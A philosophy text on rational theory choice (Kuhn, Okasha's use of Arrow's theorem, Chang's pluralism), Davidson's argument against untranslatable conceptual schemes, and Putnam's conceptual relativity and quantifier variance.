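Chemists therefore had to decide whether weights or the resemblances among metals mattered more. Kuhn thought they could disagree about this without violating any scientific standard. He described the five criteria as values that guide a choice, not rules that dictate it. Philosophers now call this methodological incommensurability, to distinguish it from differences in vocabulary. It can arise even between two scientists who use every word in the same way, if they disagree about how much simplicity matters.

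Kuhn thought scientists have good reasons for their choices, though not reasons that would compel everyone. He considered accuracy the most nearly decisive of the five criteria. He thought Priestley was unreasonable to hold out as long as he did, but denied that there was any point at which Priestley's resistance became unscientific. This denial is harder to accept, since there could be a vague boundary between reasonable and unreasonable resistance even if nobody can date it.

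### Arrow's theorem applied to theories

Kuhn thought there were many acceptable ways to combine the five values and no neutral way to choose among them. Okasha (2011) argued in *Theory Choice and Social Choice* that there might be no acceptable way at all. He based his argument on the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 proof that no voting rule can meet four conditions that all seem reasonable. Okasha replaced the candidates with theories and the voters with criteria such as accuracy and simplicity.

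Suppose we know how several theories rank on each criterion, and want a rule that turns these rankings into a single overall ranking, with ties allowed. The overall ranking must be transitive, so that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. Arrow's conditions become:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives an overall ranking however the theories rank on the separate criteria.
- Weak Pareto: if A is better than B on every criterion, A ranks above B overall.
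- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of A and B depends only on how A and B rank against each other on each criterion, not on where any other theory ranks.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no criterion such that whichever theory is better on it always ranks higher overall.

One obvious rule is majority voting, which ranks A above B if A is better on more criteria. With three theories it can fail:

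| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Simplicity | B | C | A |
| Scope | C | A | B |

Suppose theory A beats theory B on accuracy and scope, B beats theory C on accuracy and simplicity, and C beats A on simplicity and scope. Majority voting across the three criteria then puts A above B, B above C and C above A, so it doesn't produce a ranking.

This example counts only against majority voting, but Arrow's theorem covers every rule. To see why with just two criteria, suppose that A is more accurate than B, B is simpler than A, and the rule ranks A above B. By independence, the rule must then rank A above B whenever A is more accurate and B is simpler, wherever C ranks.

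Now let the order be A, B, C on accuracy and B, C, A on simplicity. The rule still puts A above B, and by weak Pareto it puts B above C, since B is better on both criteria. By transitivity, it must put A above C. But A is better than C only on accuracy, so by independence accuracy must prevail in every such conflict between A and C. Repeating this reasoning with other rankings shows that accuracy prevails for every pair of theories, which makes accuracy a dictator.

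If the rule had put B first, the same reasoning would have made simplicity the dictator. Calling A and B a tie doesn't help either, because if A ties with B and B is above C, then A is still above C, and accuracy again decides every case, including the supposed tie. Arrow proved the same result for any finite number of criteria, as long as there are at least three alternatives.

### Ways out of the result

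With only two theories, the problem disappears because majority voting satisfies all four conditions. Most of Kuhn's examples involve two theories, such as oxygen against phlogiston. But Okasha points out that scientists often face more than two options. If two quantities are correlated, for example, the first may cause the second, the second may cause the first, or something else may cause both.

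An empiricist might drop the non-dictatorship condition and rank theories by their fit with the data, using simplicity only to break ties. Okasha objects that data contain errors. A complicated theory can fit those errors and then predict new data badly, so scientists who want accurate predictions sometimes have to prefer a theory that fits the existing data less well.

Okasha prefers an approach that the economist Amartya Sen developed for voting. Arrow's rule uses only the order of the alternatives, not how far apart they are. Sen dropped this restriction and replaced the rankings with numerical scores. This doesn't help if we can stretch each criterion's scale separately, since we still can't tell whether a gain in accuracy outweighs a loss of simplicity. But if the scores are comparable across criteria, some rules meet the four conditions. In Sen's version, independence requires only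 that the order of A and B depend on their own scores.

Bayesian reasoning is Okasha's main example. Bayesians multiply a theory's prior probability (its probability before the evidence comes in) by its likelihood (the probability of the evidence if the theory is true). Suppose theories A and B have priors of 0.6 and 0.3 and likelihoods of 0.1 and 0.3. The products are 0.06 and 0.09, so B ranks higher. If A's likelihood were 0.2, the products would be 0.12 and 0.09, and A would rank higher. A has the higher prior and B the higher likelihood in both cases, so the ranking depends on the sizes of the numbers as well as their order.

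Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, doubts that this helps in most of science. Statisticians can measure a model's simplicity by counting its adjustable parameters, but biologists in the 1940s who debated whether genes were made of protein or DNA had no such parameters to count. Scientists can seemingly only rank theories by fruitfulness, not measure it. Stegenga also raises a dilemma about the Bayesian example. If simplicity and the other values help to determine the prior probabilities, we need a rule for combining them, and Arrow's theorem applies to that rule. If they don't, Bayesians have replaced the values that scientists were supposed to weigh.

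Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, replies that he never claimed the approach would work everywhere. He also corrects Stegenga's claim that scores must share a scale to be comparable. If scope and accuracy each have their own scale with a true zero, we can say that one theory has 10 per cent less scope than another and is 15 per cent more accurate. That is enough to avoid Arrow's result, provided no scores are negative.

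Even this requires more precision than scientists usually have. But they can often judge that one theory is much more accurate than another and only slightly less simple, which a bare ranking leaves out. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* offers roughly this kind of solution, in which scientists apply the same set of verdicts to each criterion. Stegenga's dilemma is weaker if they can make such comparisons, since the rule that determines the priors could then use more than rankings. They would still need to justify treating a "good" for simplicity as comparable to a "good" for accuracy.

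Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, drops the unrestricted domain condition instead. Voters could have ranked the candidates differently, but it is hard to see how the ranking of theories by simplicity could have been different. Their ranking by fit could have been, because the data could have been different. There is no reason to require a rule to handle rankings that could never arise.

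Morreau's model illustrates how much this excludes. Seven theories can be ranked in 47,293 ways, allowing for ties, so an unrestricted domain with two criteria contains more than two billion combinations of rankings. In the model, each theory is a set of possible states of the world and its simplicity is fixed, so only the data vary. Nine possible states give 2⁹ − 1 = 511 possible bodies of data, and so at most 511 combinations. The two-criterion proof above depends on simplicity ranking the same theories in different ways, which cannot happen in this model.

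Okasha accepts the point about simplicity, but replies that an impossibility result might still hold for a smaller domain. He reports a partial answer from the economist John Weymark. With two criteria, one of them fixed, and no ties on either, some rules satisfy the other three conditions. But among any three theories, a single criterion decides the order of at least one pair. Morreau himself proves a related theorem that limits the choice of rules if the criteria rank different sets of theories in enough different ways. So the restriction weakens Okasha's argument but does not refute it.

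Bradley (2013), in *Rational theory choice*, argues that a more nuanced view of how much rationality requires avoids Okasha's conclusion. Scientists might, for example, reject a theory that is worse than a rival on every criterion and leave some of the remaining theories unranked.

Okasha's argument therefore shows that rankings alone are a poor basis for choosing between theories, not that scientists can't choose rationally. Sen's approach leads back to Kuhn's original problem, since many different rules become acceptable once the scores are comparable. Okasha leaves open whether further requirements of rationality could narrow these rules to one.

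### Keeping rival systems

If scientists can reasonably weigh the values differently, it may be a mistake for all of them to choose the same theory. Kuhn noted that if Kepler and others had not found reasons to adopt Copernicus's system before it was more accurate, nobody would have made it more accurate.

Hasok Chang goes further in *Is Water H₂O?* (2012), where he argues that chemists gave up phlogiston too early. Lavoisier's system also had serious faults. He believed that all acids contain oxygen, though hydrochloric acid contains none, and that heat is a weightless substance called caloric. Under the phlogiston system, chemists could still ask why metals share many properties, a question they dropped under Lavoisier's. The question was reasonable, since physicists now explain many of these properties by electrons that move freely through the metal. Chang suggests that chemists who kept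 working with phlogiston might have reached ideas about energy or electrons sooner.

His general case for pluralism rests on two kinds of benefit. The first comes from tolerating several systems, which leaves scientists with alternatives if one fails and lets them use different systems for different problems. The second comes from interaction, when scientists borrow results from another system or compete with it. Priestley and Lavoisier were competitors, and Lavoisier also built his theory of combustion partly on the gas that Priestley had described to him.

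Nobody can know what chemists would have discovered if they had kept phlogiston. Geoffrey Blumenthal and James Ladyman have argued that phlogiston theories ran into growing problems between 1766 and 1791, which would make it reasonable for chemists to give them up. Keeping a system in use also takes time that researchers could spend on something else. Chang accepts that resources are limited and doesn't recommend keeping every system.

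His argument is most convincing where the older system still explains something that its rival doesn't, as phlogiston did with metals. But it doesn't show that the two systems are equally good, since chemists could have had good reason to keep a few people working on phlogiston even if Lavoisier's system was better overall.

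## Davidson's argument against untranslatable schemes

Kuhn came to think that the vocabularies of any two communities differ only in places. Davidson made the stronger claim that we can't make sense of a conceptual scheme completely different from our own. He thought that talk of such schemes relies on a misleading picture of people looking at one world from different points of view. We can compare two points of view only if we can place both on the same map, and if we can do that, they aren't beyond comparison. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf claimed that the metaphysics of Hopi, a Native American language, can't be "calibrated" with that of English, but he used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean.

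Sankey (1990), in *In defence of untranslatability*, points out that this complaint applies only to people who express in their own language the ideas they say it can't express. Davidson also gave two broader arguments, one about languages we can't translate at all and one about languages we can translate only in part.

### Languages that we can't translate at all

The argument about total failure goes roughly like this:

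1. People have different conceptual schemes only if nobody can translate their languages into each other.
2. A completely different scheme would therefore belong to a language that we can't translate at all, so we would need some other reason to call it a language.
3. The reason would have to be that it organises something or fits something, and that this something is either the world or experience.
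4. A language can organise only things that its speakers tell apart, and if they tell apart the same things as we do, we can translate much of what they say.
5. For a scheme to fit all the possible evidence is just for it to be true.
6. We don't understand what it is for the sentences of a language to be true apart from translating them into a language we know.
7. So neither organising nor fitting gives us a reason to call something a language if we can't translate it, and the idea of a completely different scheme makes no sense.

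Davidson identified a scheme with a set of languages that people can translate into one another. On this definition, speakers of English and French can share a scheme. He tied schemes to languages because he thought that nobody could lose their language and still think. It follows that nobody can put their own scheme aside to compare it with others.

A much shorter argument for the same conclusion is that if we can't interpret what some creatures are doing, we have no evidence that they are speaking. Davidson believed this but didn't want to assume it, since it comes close to making translatability part of the definition of a language. Sankey thinks it is false, because people often recognise a language before they understand it. Codebreakers can tell that a message is in code before they break it, and travellers can tell that the locals are talking. These are good examples of languages that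 someone hasn't translated yet, but they are less convincing as examples of languages that nobody could translate, since we probably take the locals to be talking because we expect to be able to learn what they are saying.

### Organising and fitting

Davidson thought that organising the world, like organising a closet, means arranging the things in it. Someone told to organise a closet but leave its shoes and shirts alone wouldn't know what to do. Speakers likewise have to sort the objects in the world, and if they sort the same objects as we do, we can say where their classification differs from ours. They may have a word for a group of things that no word or phrase of ours picks out, but we can discover this only because we have translated most of the rest of their language. The same applies to organising experience. If a language sorts events such as stubbing a toe or hearing an oboe,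 its speakers must tell these events apart much as we do.

Sankey objects that Davidson infers what languages could exist from what we could recognise as a language. Organising the world might be part of what makes something a language, even if no outsider could tell that its speakers were doing so. To deny this, Davidson seems to need verificationism, the view that an idea has meaning only if we can test whether it applies to something. Few philosophers now accept verificationism, so the claim that a completely untranslatable language couldn't exist looks too strong. But a relativist who claims to have found one still has to explain how she knows it is a language.

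The other option was that a scheme fits experience. This option concerns whole sentences, which people can use to make predictions. A theory can fit the evidence collected so far and still be false, but Davidson had in mind all possible evidence, past, present and future. He held that fitting all of it just means being true. "My skin is warm" is true if and only if my skin is warm, and we don't need to add that the sentence fits a fact or an experience. An alternative scheme would then have to be "largely true but not translatable".

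The step from fitting all the evidence to being true is doubtful. Sankey points out that a theory could predict every observation and still be wrong about what nobody can observe. And if Quine was right that two conflicting theories can both fit every possible observation, then at least one of them is false despite fitting all the evidence. But Davidson may not need this step. As Sankey concedes, if we can't translate a sentence, we can't translate its negation either, and ordinarily one of the two is true. Anyone who believes in untranslatable languages must therefore make sense of untranslatable truths, whether or not the speakers' theories fit the evidence.

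### Truth and translation

To argue that we can't make sense of untranslatable truths, Davidson relied on Convention T, a test for theories of truth that the logician Alfred Tarski devised. A theory of truth for a language passes the test only if it entails, for every sentence of that language, a theorem of the form:

s is true if and only if p

Here s stands for a name or description of the sentence, and p for a translation of the sentence into the language in which we state the theory. An English theory of truth for French should entail that "La neige est blanche" is true if and only if snow is white. In an English theory of truth for English, each sentence can serve as its own translation, so the theory should entail that "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

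Together, these theorems determine which sentences of the language the word "true" applies to, though each one looks trivial. Since the language has infinitely many sentences, a theory has to derive the theorems from rules for words and constructions rather than list them. One rule for French would be that a sentence formed by joining A and B with "et" is true if and only if A and B are both true.

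In a theorem of the form "s is true if and only if p", Convention T requires p to translate s. Since snow is white and grass is green, it is correct to say that "La neige est blanche" is true if and only if grass is green. But a theory that entailed this would fail the test if it didn't also entail that the French sentence is true if and only if snow is white, because "Grass is green" doesn't translate it. Davidson thought that Convention T captures our best intuition about how we use the concept of truth. Since the convention relies on translation into a language we know, he saw little hope for a test of an alien scheme if the test requires us to separate truth from translation.

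But Convention T constrains our theories of truth, not what can be true. If a sentence has no English translation, then an English theory of truth has no theorem about it. It doesn't follow that the sentence isn't true, or that we can't understand the suggestion that it might be true.

Sankey imagines a linguist who becomes fluent in a language, Alien, that she can't translate into English. She notices that Alien speakers attach a certain word to the names of sentences, and that they can assert the result exactly when they can assert the sentence itself. "Is true" works this way in English, because we can assert "'Snow is white' is true" exactly when we can assert "Snow is white". So the linguist has good reason to think the word is Alien for "true", although she can't say in English what would make any particular Alien sentence true. Convention T doesn't require a theory of truth to be in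 English, so Alien speakers could also state one for Alien in Alien, using each sentence as its own translation.

It is harder to see how the linguist could have learned Alien if she couldn't translate any of it. To learn the Alien words for rain or food, she presumably had to notice what was happening when people used them, and she could describe that in English. So the example is more convincing if only part of Alien is untranslatable.

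Davidson accepted that translation can fail locally, and this causes trouble for his argument. Sankey asks what he could say about a single untranslatable sentence in a language that we can otherwise translate. The sentence or its negation is presumably true, so there is at least one untranslatable truth. English speakers could state it by borrowing the foreign words, but it would already have been true before they did. If Davidson can make sense of one such truth, he can't reject the idea of untranslatable truths as unintelligible.

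### Truths that we could never express

Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. This seems possible, because small losses at each step in a chain of translations could add up. If fifty translators in a row each lost a random 5 per cent of the sentences, only about 8 per cent would survive.

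Davidson replied by asking how we know that the Saturnian is translating Plutonian. The Saturnian may seem to tell us so, but then we should wonder whether we have translated his words correctly. That doubt would be sensible if we had only just met the Saturnians. But if we had traded with them successfully for years, it would be odd to distrust our whole translation because of what they told us about Pluto. Davidson claimed only that the example adds nothing new to the discussion. That is fair if he had other grounds for thinking that we can't recognise a language without translating it, but his reply to the example doesn't provide any.

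Thomas Nagel raised a similar possibility about minds in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), in an argument that Edward (2009) examines in *Nagel on Conceivability*. Nagel considers people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They will never conceive of some things that we can, and there could be beings whose minds surpass ours as much as ours surpass the minds of these people. We can't describe what those beings know, but our general concepts of truth and existence let us understand that there might be such truths. Nagel took Davidson to deny this, and he called the denial a form of idealism, on which nothing exists unless people like us could conceive of it. He thought this view "seems crazily self-important" given how small a part of the universe we are.

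Edward replies that Nagel never discusses Davidson's appeal to Tarski, and that Davidson can agree that some truths are beyond us. He imagines a child who knows how to play chess and asks why a player has resigned. The opponent could force checkmate in four moves, and the players can explain how using only words the child knows, such as "king" and "move". The child can't follow the explanation and, according to the players' tests, never will. So a person's language can express truths that the person can't understand. Perhaps superior beings know truths we could never grasp, even though our language could express them all.

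This works for truths that are too complicated for us, but not for truths that require concepts we can't acquire. Imagine a community in which everyone stops developing at nine and whose language has no words for calculus. Whether their language can express the truths of calculus depends on what additions we allow:

- If we allow no new words, then it can't. But English in 1700 couldn't express much of modern physics either, so in this sense there have always been truths that a given language couldn't express.
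- If we allow any words that the speakers could learn to use, then it still can't. Our own language may be limited in the same way.
- If we allow words that only outsiders could use, then it can. But Sankey notes that nothing in principle prevents people from adding the whole of one language to another, so in this sense any language can express anything.

Davidson's claim that every truth is expressible in our language is therefore either trivial or open to Nagel's objection. Davidson could correctly reply that nobody can give an example of a truth that we could never express, but Nagel doesn't claim to have one.

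### Concepts and beliefs

Davidson's second argument is about partial failure of translation, and it starts from Quine's problem of the linguist who has no dictionary. Suppose the linguist can tell which sentences a speaker holds true, but not what they mean. A speaker holds a sentence true partly because of what it means to him and partly because of what he believes. So the linguist can't work out his beliefs without knowing what his sentences mean, or what they mean without knowing something about his beliefs.

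Davidson's example is about boats. Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but the smaller mast is in front of the rudder post on a ketch and behind it on a yawl. You see a ketch sail past, and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." There are two obvious ways to interpret him:

| Interpretation | What he means by "yawl" | What he believes |
|---|---|---|
| He has mistaken the boat | A yawl | The boat is a yawl (false) |
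| He uses the word differently | A ketch | The boat is a ketch (true) |

Davidson thinks the second interpretation is more plausible if the speaker has good eyesight and a clear view. We change our view of what he means so that we can credit him with reasonable beliefs. A linguist starting from nothing has to do this on a much larger scale. She assumes the speaker is mostly right and looks for an interpretation on which he holds sentences true when, as far as she can tell, they are true. This is the principle of charity, and it allows for mistakes she can explain, such as taking a distant ketch for a yawl.

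Davidson held that an interpreter must be charitable and assume that most of a speaker's beliefs are true. If a linguist allowed that a speaker might be wrong most of the time, the speaker's saying "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past would be no reason to think he is talking about rabbits rather than giraffes. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998) explains that he later supported charity with the claim that an interpreter works out what an utterance means by finding something in the surroundings that causes both the speaker's utterance and her own response. If beliefs get their content this way, a speaker's beliefs can't be mostly false or very different from the interpreter's.

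Charity still leaves some disagreements. Suppose foreign speakers reject a sentence whose best translation is something we firmly believe. We can say that they have a different concept, or that they have the same concept but a different opinion. Davidson held that no general principle or evidence can force us to choose between these descriptions. He concluded that partial failures of translation give no more solid meaning to the idea of a different scheme than total failures do.

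A change of vocabulary doesn't establish a change of concepts either. Davidson imagined being a government minister who orders people to stop using words for thoughts and feelings and to talk about bodily states instead. Even if people obey, the minister can't tell whether their concepts have changed, because they may be using the new phrases just as they used the old words.

Still, we often have evidence about whether people differ in concepts or beliefs. You could ask your companion to point to the smaller mast and to say which boats he calls ketches. His answers would help to show whether he had misjudged the boat or misused the word, and Davidson himself thinks that one interpretation can be more plausible than the other. The two kinds of difference can be distinct even if there is no sharp line between them. Davidson is more convincing when he says that we can make such comparisons only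 if we agree about much else. You couldn't interpret your companion's remark about the yawl if you also had to wonder what he meant by "look" and "that".

Sankey thinks charity is a bad rule for interpreting scientific theories, since so many have been badly wrong. A historian shouldn't reinterpret everything Priestley wrote about phlogiston so that it comes out true. Davidson can accept this, because he allows for explicable error and because Priestley had plenty of true beliefs about candles and jars. Charity requires a speaker to be right about most things, but not about every subject. Sankey also points out that someone who learns a language by living among its speakers can be charitable to them without translating anything, so charity doesn't by itself rule out untranslatable vocabulary.

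Lo Monaco (2009), in *De la crítica de Davidson a la idea de relativismo conceptual*, argues that partial failure of translation may support the most interesting form of relativism. He thinks we can always translate between schemes if we don't expect the translation to be exact, and that this inexactness is a reason to say there is more than one scheme. It isn't clear that this counts against Davidson. Suppose two translation manuals fit the evidence equally well, but the foreign speakers share our concepts according to only one of them. If no fact decides between the manuals, no fact makes it true that the speakers have a different scheme.

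### Schemes that aren't languages

Wang (2009), in *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism*, rejects the first step of the argument about total failure of translation. He points out that nobody thinks all Chinese speakers share a scheme just because they speak Chinese. He also takes a scheme to be the system of categories that determines which sentences can be true or false, not a set of sentences that people believe. Schemes in this sense are much like Kuhn's vocabularies and Carnap's frameworks. Because a scheme can't itself be true, Wang argues, Davidson was wrong to describe an alternative scheme as largely true but not translatable.

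Wang's example comes from traditional Chinese medicine, which explains disease as an imbalance between yin and yang. A Chinese physician says that an excess of yin in the spleen causes a painful spleen. According to Wang, a Western physician wouldn't call this false. She can't see what would count for or against it, so for her the question of whether it is true doesn't arise. In his view, people with rival schemes differ over which sentences have truth values, not over which of them are true.

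Wang is probably right that some differences between schemes are like this. But the Western physician could also say there is no such thing as yin, so no spleen can have too much of it and the claim is false. Whether a claim about something that doesn't exist is false, or neither true nor false, is a general question about language, and people can ask it about claims they fully understand. Wang also holds that rival schemes have no truths in common, which is hard to believe of the two physicians, who can agree that the patient is in pain and that he felt better last week.

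Wang also suggests that schemes could organise our ordinary experience of trees, rivers and other people. Davidson assumed that they would have to organise raw sensation or a world that nobody has yet described. Wang's proposal avoids the difficulty of organising something without parts, since trees and rivers are already distinct things. But if people with different schemes share this experience, they can presumably talk to each other about trees and rivers. So the proposal could explain how schemes differ in part, but it makes a total failure of translation less likely.

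### What is left of relativism

Davidson thought that if we can't make sense of saying that schemes differ, we can't make sense of saying that they are the same, so he didn't conclude that everyone shares one scheme. Strictly speaking, he would even have to stop saying that Old and New, the two languages in the whale case, express one scheme, since the word "scheme" would no longer mark any contrast.

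Davidson accepted that the truth of a sentence is relative to its language, but he did not think this threatened objectivity. Goldberg (2012), in *Davidson, Dualism, and Truth*, argues that Davidson illustrated a way to keep the distinction between scheme and content. In earlier work that Wang quotes, Goldberg describes a scheme as everything that language contributes to the truth of our sentences, and content as everything that comes from outside language. Even Davidson could accept that distinction, but it amounts only to the familiar point that what a sentence says depends on what its words mean.

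Davidson's arguments are most effective against relativists who claim to know of people whose whole way of thinking is untranslatable, and who say that different things are true for those people. Such a relativist needs evidence that these people have beliefs at all, and it is hard to see how she could get it without finding out what some of those beliefs are. Davidson's arguments don't rule out that such people exist, or that there are truths we could never express.

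Davidson's arguments also don't affect relativists who adopt MacFarlane's account of truth, since their relativism doesn't require untranslatable schemes. They don't affect Kuhn's later view either, because it allows only local failures of translation.

The principle of charity gives us a way to compare schemes, since people who agree about most things can look for evidence about the things they disagree on. But it doesn't show that their concepts are equally good, since an interpreter could find even the speakers of Calendar right about most things.

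## Different ontologies that describe the same facts

Davidson argued that people have different conceptual schemes only if nobody can translate their languages into each other. Putnam replied with an example in which translation is easy but the speakers still seem to disagree about what exists. He concluded that people can describe the same facts equally well with different ontologies, a claim he called conceptual relativity.

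### Three objects or seven

In a world with just three individuals, a, b and c, none of which has smaller parts, a speaker of what Putnam called Carnap's language counts three objects. A second speaker, the Polish logician, thinks that any two things make up a further thing, their sum, even if they are far apart. He counts seven objects: a, b, c, a+b, a+c, b+c and a+b+c. Marvan (2016), in *Conceptual Relativity Meets Realism in Metaphysics*, explains that Putnam was alluding to Stanisław Leśniewski, who created mereology, the first formal theory of parts and wholes. By the Polish logician's count, n individuals give 2ⁿ − 1 objects, because each individual is either in a combination or out of it, and the empty combination doesn't count.

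Suppose that a is red all over and that b and c are black all over. The two speakers can then translate each other's sentences:

| Polish logician's language | Carnap's language |
|---|---|
| There are exactly seven objects | There are exactly three objects |
| There is an object that is partly red and partly black | There is a red object and there is a black object |
| There are exactly three objects that are black all over | There are exactly two black objects |

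All six sentences are true. In the last row, the logician is counting b, c and b+c. The middle row shows the apparent conflict best. None of a, b and c has two colours, so someone who took the logician's sentence to be in Carnap's language would reject it. The logician translates Carnap's sentences into his own language by replacing "object" with "object that has no smaller parts".

Putnam thought it made no sense to ask how many objects there really are until we settle how to use "object" and "exist". Once we have, the answer is no longer up to us, so a speaker of Carnap's language who counted four objects in this world would be wrong.

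### Why Putnam rejected a single inventory

Putnam was attacking a view he called metaphysical realism. *Putnam, Languages and Worlds* (Raatikainen 2001) lists its three parts: there is exactly one true and complete description of the world, the world has a built-in structure, and truth is a correspondence between words and things. In the late 1970s Putnam proposed an alternative, internal realism, which denied all three and identified truth with what people would accept under ideal conditions.

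Putnam meant the three-object world to refute the idea of one complete description, which would have to list everything there is. Carnap and the logician each make a list that is complete by its maker's standards, but we can't merge the two because no world contains both exactly three objects and exactly seven.

A realist might reply that both speakers are cutting up the same dough, as in Boghossian's comparison. Putnam asked in response, "What are the parts of this dough?" If the realist lists all seven combinations, she has given the Polish logician's description rather than a neutral one. Putnam's response doesn't affect Boghossian, whose argument requires only that there is some dough, but it is a good answer to anyone who claims to know what the dough contains before choosing a way to count.

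Putnam later abandoned most of internal realism. He accepted that some truths can't be verified, and he stopped saying that minds divide the world into objects. According to Marvan, Putnam never gave up conceptual relativity, which he came to regard as compatible with realism. He distinguished it from the less surprising fact that a physicist can describe a study as a collection of particles while its owner describes it as a desk and some chairs. Those two descriptions don't appear to conflict, and nobody knows how to convert one into the other, whereas the descriptions of the three-object world appear to conflict but are easy to convert.

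### The realist's answer

The most natural realist answer is that the two speakers define "object" differently. In Carnap's language it applies to individuals, and in the logician's to individuals and their sums. Both then describe the same world without contradicting each other, just as speakers of Old and New did when they used "fish" in two senses.

Putnam rejected this answer. He held that "object" keeps its meaning and that the speakers only use it differently, just as someone can say "There is too much coffee on the table" about full mugs, a spill or bags of beans. The distinction seems to matter little here, because if the speakers are making different claims, they aren't contradicting each other, whether or not we call the difference one of meaning.

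The realist's answer has a bigger problem, which is that the speakers would still seem to disagree if they never used the word "object". To say that there are exactly three things, we need only the vocabulary of logic:

There are x, y and z, all different from one another, and everything is identical to x, y or z.

Sud and Manley's *Quantifier Variance* credits the philosopher Theodore Sider with observing that people who differ about composition will also differ about counting sentences like this one. If Carnap and the logician mean different things by the sentence, they must differ over the meaning of "there are" and "everything".

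Many realists think that "there is" has only one meaning that matters here. Koslicki (2005), in *On the Substantive Nature of Disagreements in Ontology*, puts their challenge as a dilemma. If the world contains enough things to make the logician's claim true, Carnap has left four things out, and if it doesn't, the logician believes in four things that don't exist. This argument is strong if "contains" has the same meaning throughout, but Putnam's side denies that it does. Koslicki also asks why we shouldn't conclude that there is only one theory if every claim of each theory translates into the other. Putnam could accept that conclusion and add that the one theory has no single list of objects.

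Raatikainen objects that Putnam confused languages with theories. A person could speak the Polish logician's language, including its word for "part", and still deny that every pair of things has a sum. That claim is a postulate of the logician's theory, and it could be false. Raatikainen is right about formal languages, in which logicians settle what the sentences mean before anyone asserts them. His point is less clear for a community that has always spoken as the Polish logician does. Suppose its members thought it too obvious to question that every pair of things has a sum, and made no mistakes about colours or positions that we could detect. An interpreter might reasonably decide that they meant something different from us by "there is".

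### Quantifier variance

The philosopher Eli Hirsch turned this thought into a general view called quantifier variance. Logicians call "there is" the existential quantifier. For Hirsch and Warren, in *Quantifier Variance*, an expression in another language counts as an existential quantifier if its speakers reason with it as we do with "there is". Roughly, they follow two rules:

- Introduction: from "a is F", infer "There is an F".
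- Elimination: if a claim that doesn't mention a follows from "a is F", without further assumptions about a, infer it from "There is an F".

Modest quantifier variance holds that many possible languages have expressions that obey these rules but differ in meaning, so that if we translated one of them by another, we would make the speakers wrong on a massive scale. Strong quantifier variance adds that if two such languages are equivalent, neither is a metaphysically better description of reality. Two languages are equivalent if, for every sentence of either one, the other has a sentence that is true in exactly the same possible circumstances. (For sentences such as "I am hungry", this has to hold in every context of use.)

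Hirsch's main target is a dispute about composition. Mereological nihilists hold that nothing has parts, so there are no chairs, only simples (things without parts) arranged chairwise. Mereological universalists hold that any things at all make up a further thing. Sud and Manley imagine a tribe in which everyone talks like a nihilist in daily life and another in which everyone talks like a universalist. If we took the nihilist tribe's "there is" to mean what ours does, we would have to say they are wrong every day about the furniture in front of them, although they move around it as well as we do. It is more charitable to interpret both tribes as speaking the truth.

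If so, two philosophers who use "there is" in these ways are not contradicting each other. Hirsch thinks they could still ask which of them is right in English, but should settle this by studying English. Ordinary speakers say that there are trout and turkeys but no objects made of a trout and a turkey, so both philosophers are often wrong if they are speaking English.

Modest variance alone doesn't have this deflating effect. Sider accepts modest variance but holds that one meaning of "there is" is privileged, so nihilists and universalists can still have a real dispute by agreeing to use that meaning.

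### What does not follow

Quantifier variance doesn't imply that objects depend on us. If all English speakers adopted the nihilists' language, the sentence "There are no tables" would become true only because its meaning had changed, and every table would still be there. Similarly, Hirsch and Warren note that people didn't invent planets when they invented the concept of a planet. Quantifier variance doesn't support Goodman's claim that people made the stars.

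Strong variance doesn't imply that all languages are equally good either. It makes two languages metaphysically equal only if they are equivalent, so a language that can distinguish more possible circumstances may be better. People can also have practical reasons to prefer one of two equivalent languages. Hirsch's invented language Contacti is an extreme case. Its speakers say that when two things touch, they exchange all their properties, including their positions and what they are made of. If someone sets a cup on a table, Contacti speakers say that the cup has become wooden and gained four legs, while the table has become a small china thing on top of it. Contacti appears to be equivalent to English, so strong variance gives English no metaphysical advantage, but it is hard to imagine anyone growing up speaking Contacti.

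This definition of equivalence is quite permissive. All necessary truths are true in every possible circumstance, so if "Any two things have a sum" is a necessary truth in the universalists' language, then "Everything is identical to itself" is an adequate translation of it. Koslicki expected the core doctrines of rival ontologies to resist translation, and they translate here only because the standard is so low. Hirsch and Warren think the standard is right for judging languages as tools for describing the world, but they admit that it can miss something about belief. Suppose a universalist sees a brown dog beside a green turtle and says, "There is something here that is partly brown and partly green." English speakers can say when this is true, but they may have no sentence that expresses exactly what she believes.

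Two languages can fail to be equivalent even by this standard. If every piece of matter has smaller pieces, a nihilist has no simples to arrange chairwise. Rossberg (2008), in *On the Logic of Quantifier Variance*, doubts that even ordinary English has sentences to match some claims about sums of infinitely many pieces of such matter. He also worries about claims of possibility. "There could have been exactly two objects" is true in Carnap's language but false in the Polish logician's, since 2ⁿ − 1 never equals 2. The logician can translate the claim as "There could have been exactly two objects with no smaller parts", but Rossberg sees no guarantee that such a translation will always be available.

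### The collapse argument

Hirsch insists that "there is" obeys the same logical rules in all these languages. According to the collapse argument, two quantifiers that obey the same rules can't differ in meaning in the way he needs. The argument starts with a single language that contains both the universalists' quantifier, "there is₁", and the nihilists', "there is₂".

1. There is₁ a chair. (Universalists accept this.)
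2. Suppose that a is a chair, where a is a new name.
3. Then there is₂ a chair. (Introduction rule for "there is₂".)
4. Line 3 doesn't mention a, so it follows from line 1 alone. (Elimination rule for "there is₁".)

By the same reasoning, whatever there is₂, there is₁. The two quantifiers are therefore interchangeable, and universalists and nihilists can't both be right about chairs. Rossberg concludes that Hirsch's principles are inconsistent. He thinks ontologists argue in ordinary English with the new quantifiers added, so the two quantifiers end up in one language.

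Hirsch and Warren reply that quantifier variance concerns separate languages. A nihilist who says that "Bugs is a bunny" is true in the universalists' language hasn't said that Bugs is a bunny. Likewise, if some people called sharks "dogs", we could agree that "Dogs live in the sea" was true in their language without believing that dogs do. The nihilists' own language has no name "Bugs", so they can't apply their introduction rule to it. This answers the argument as it stands, but it means that nobody can add another language's quantifier and all its names to their own language and keep both sets of rules unrestricted.

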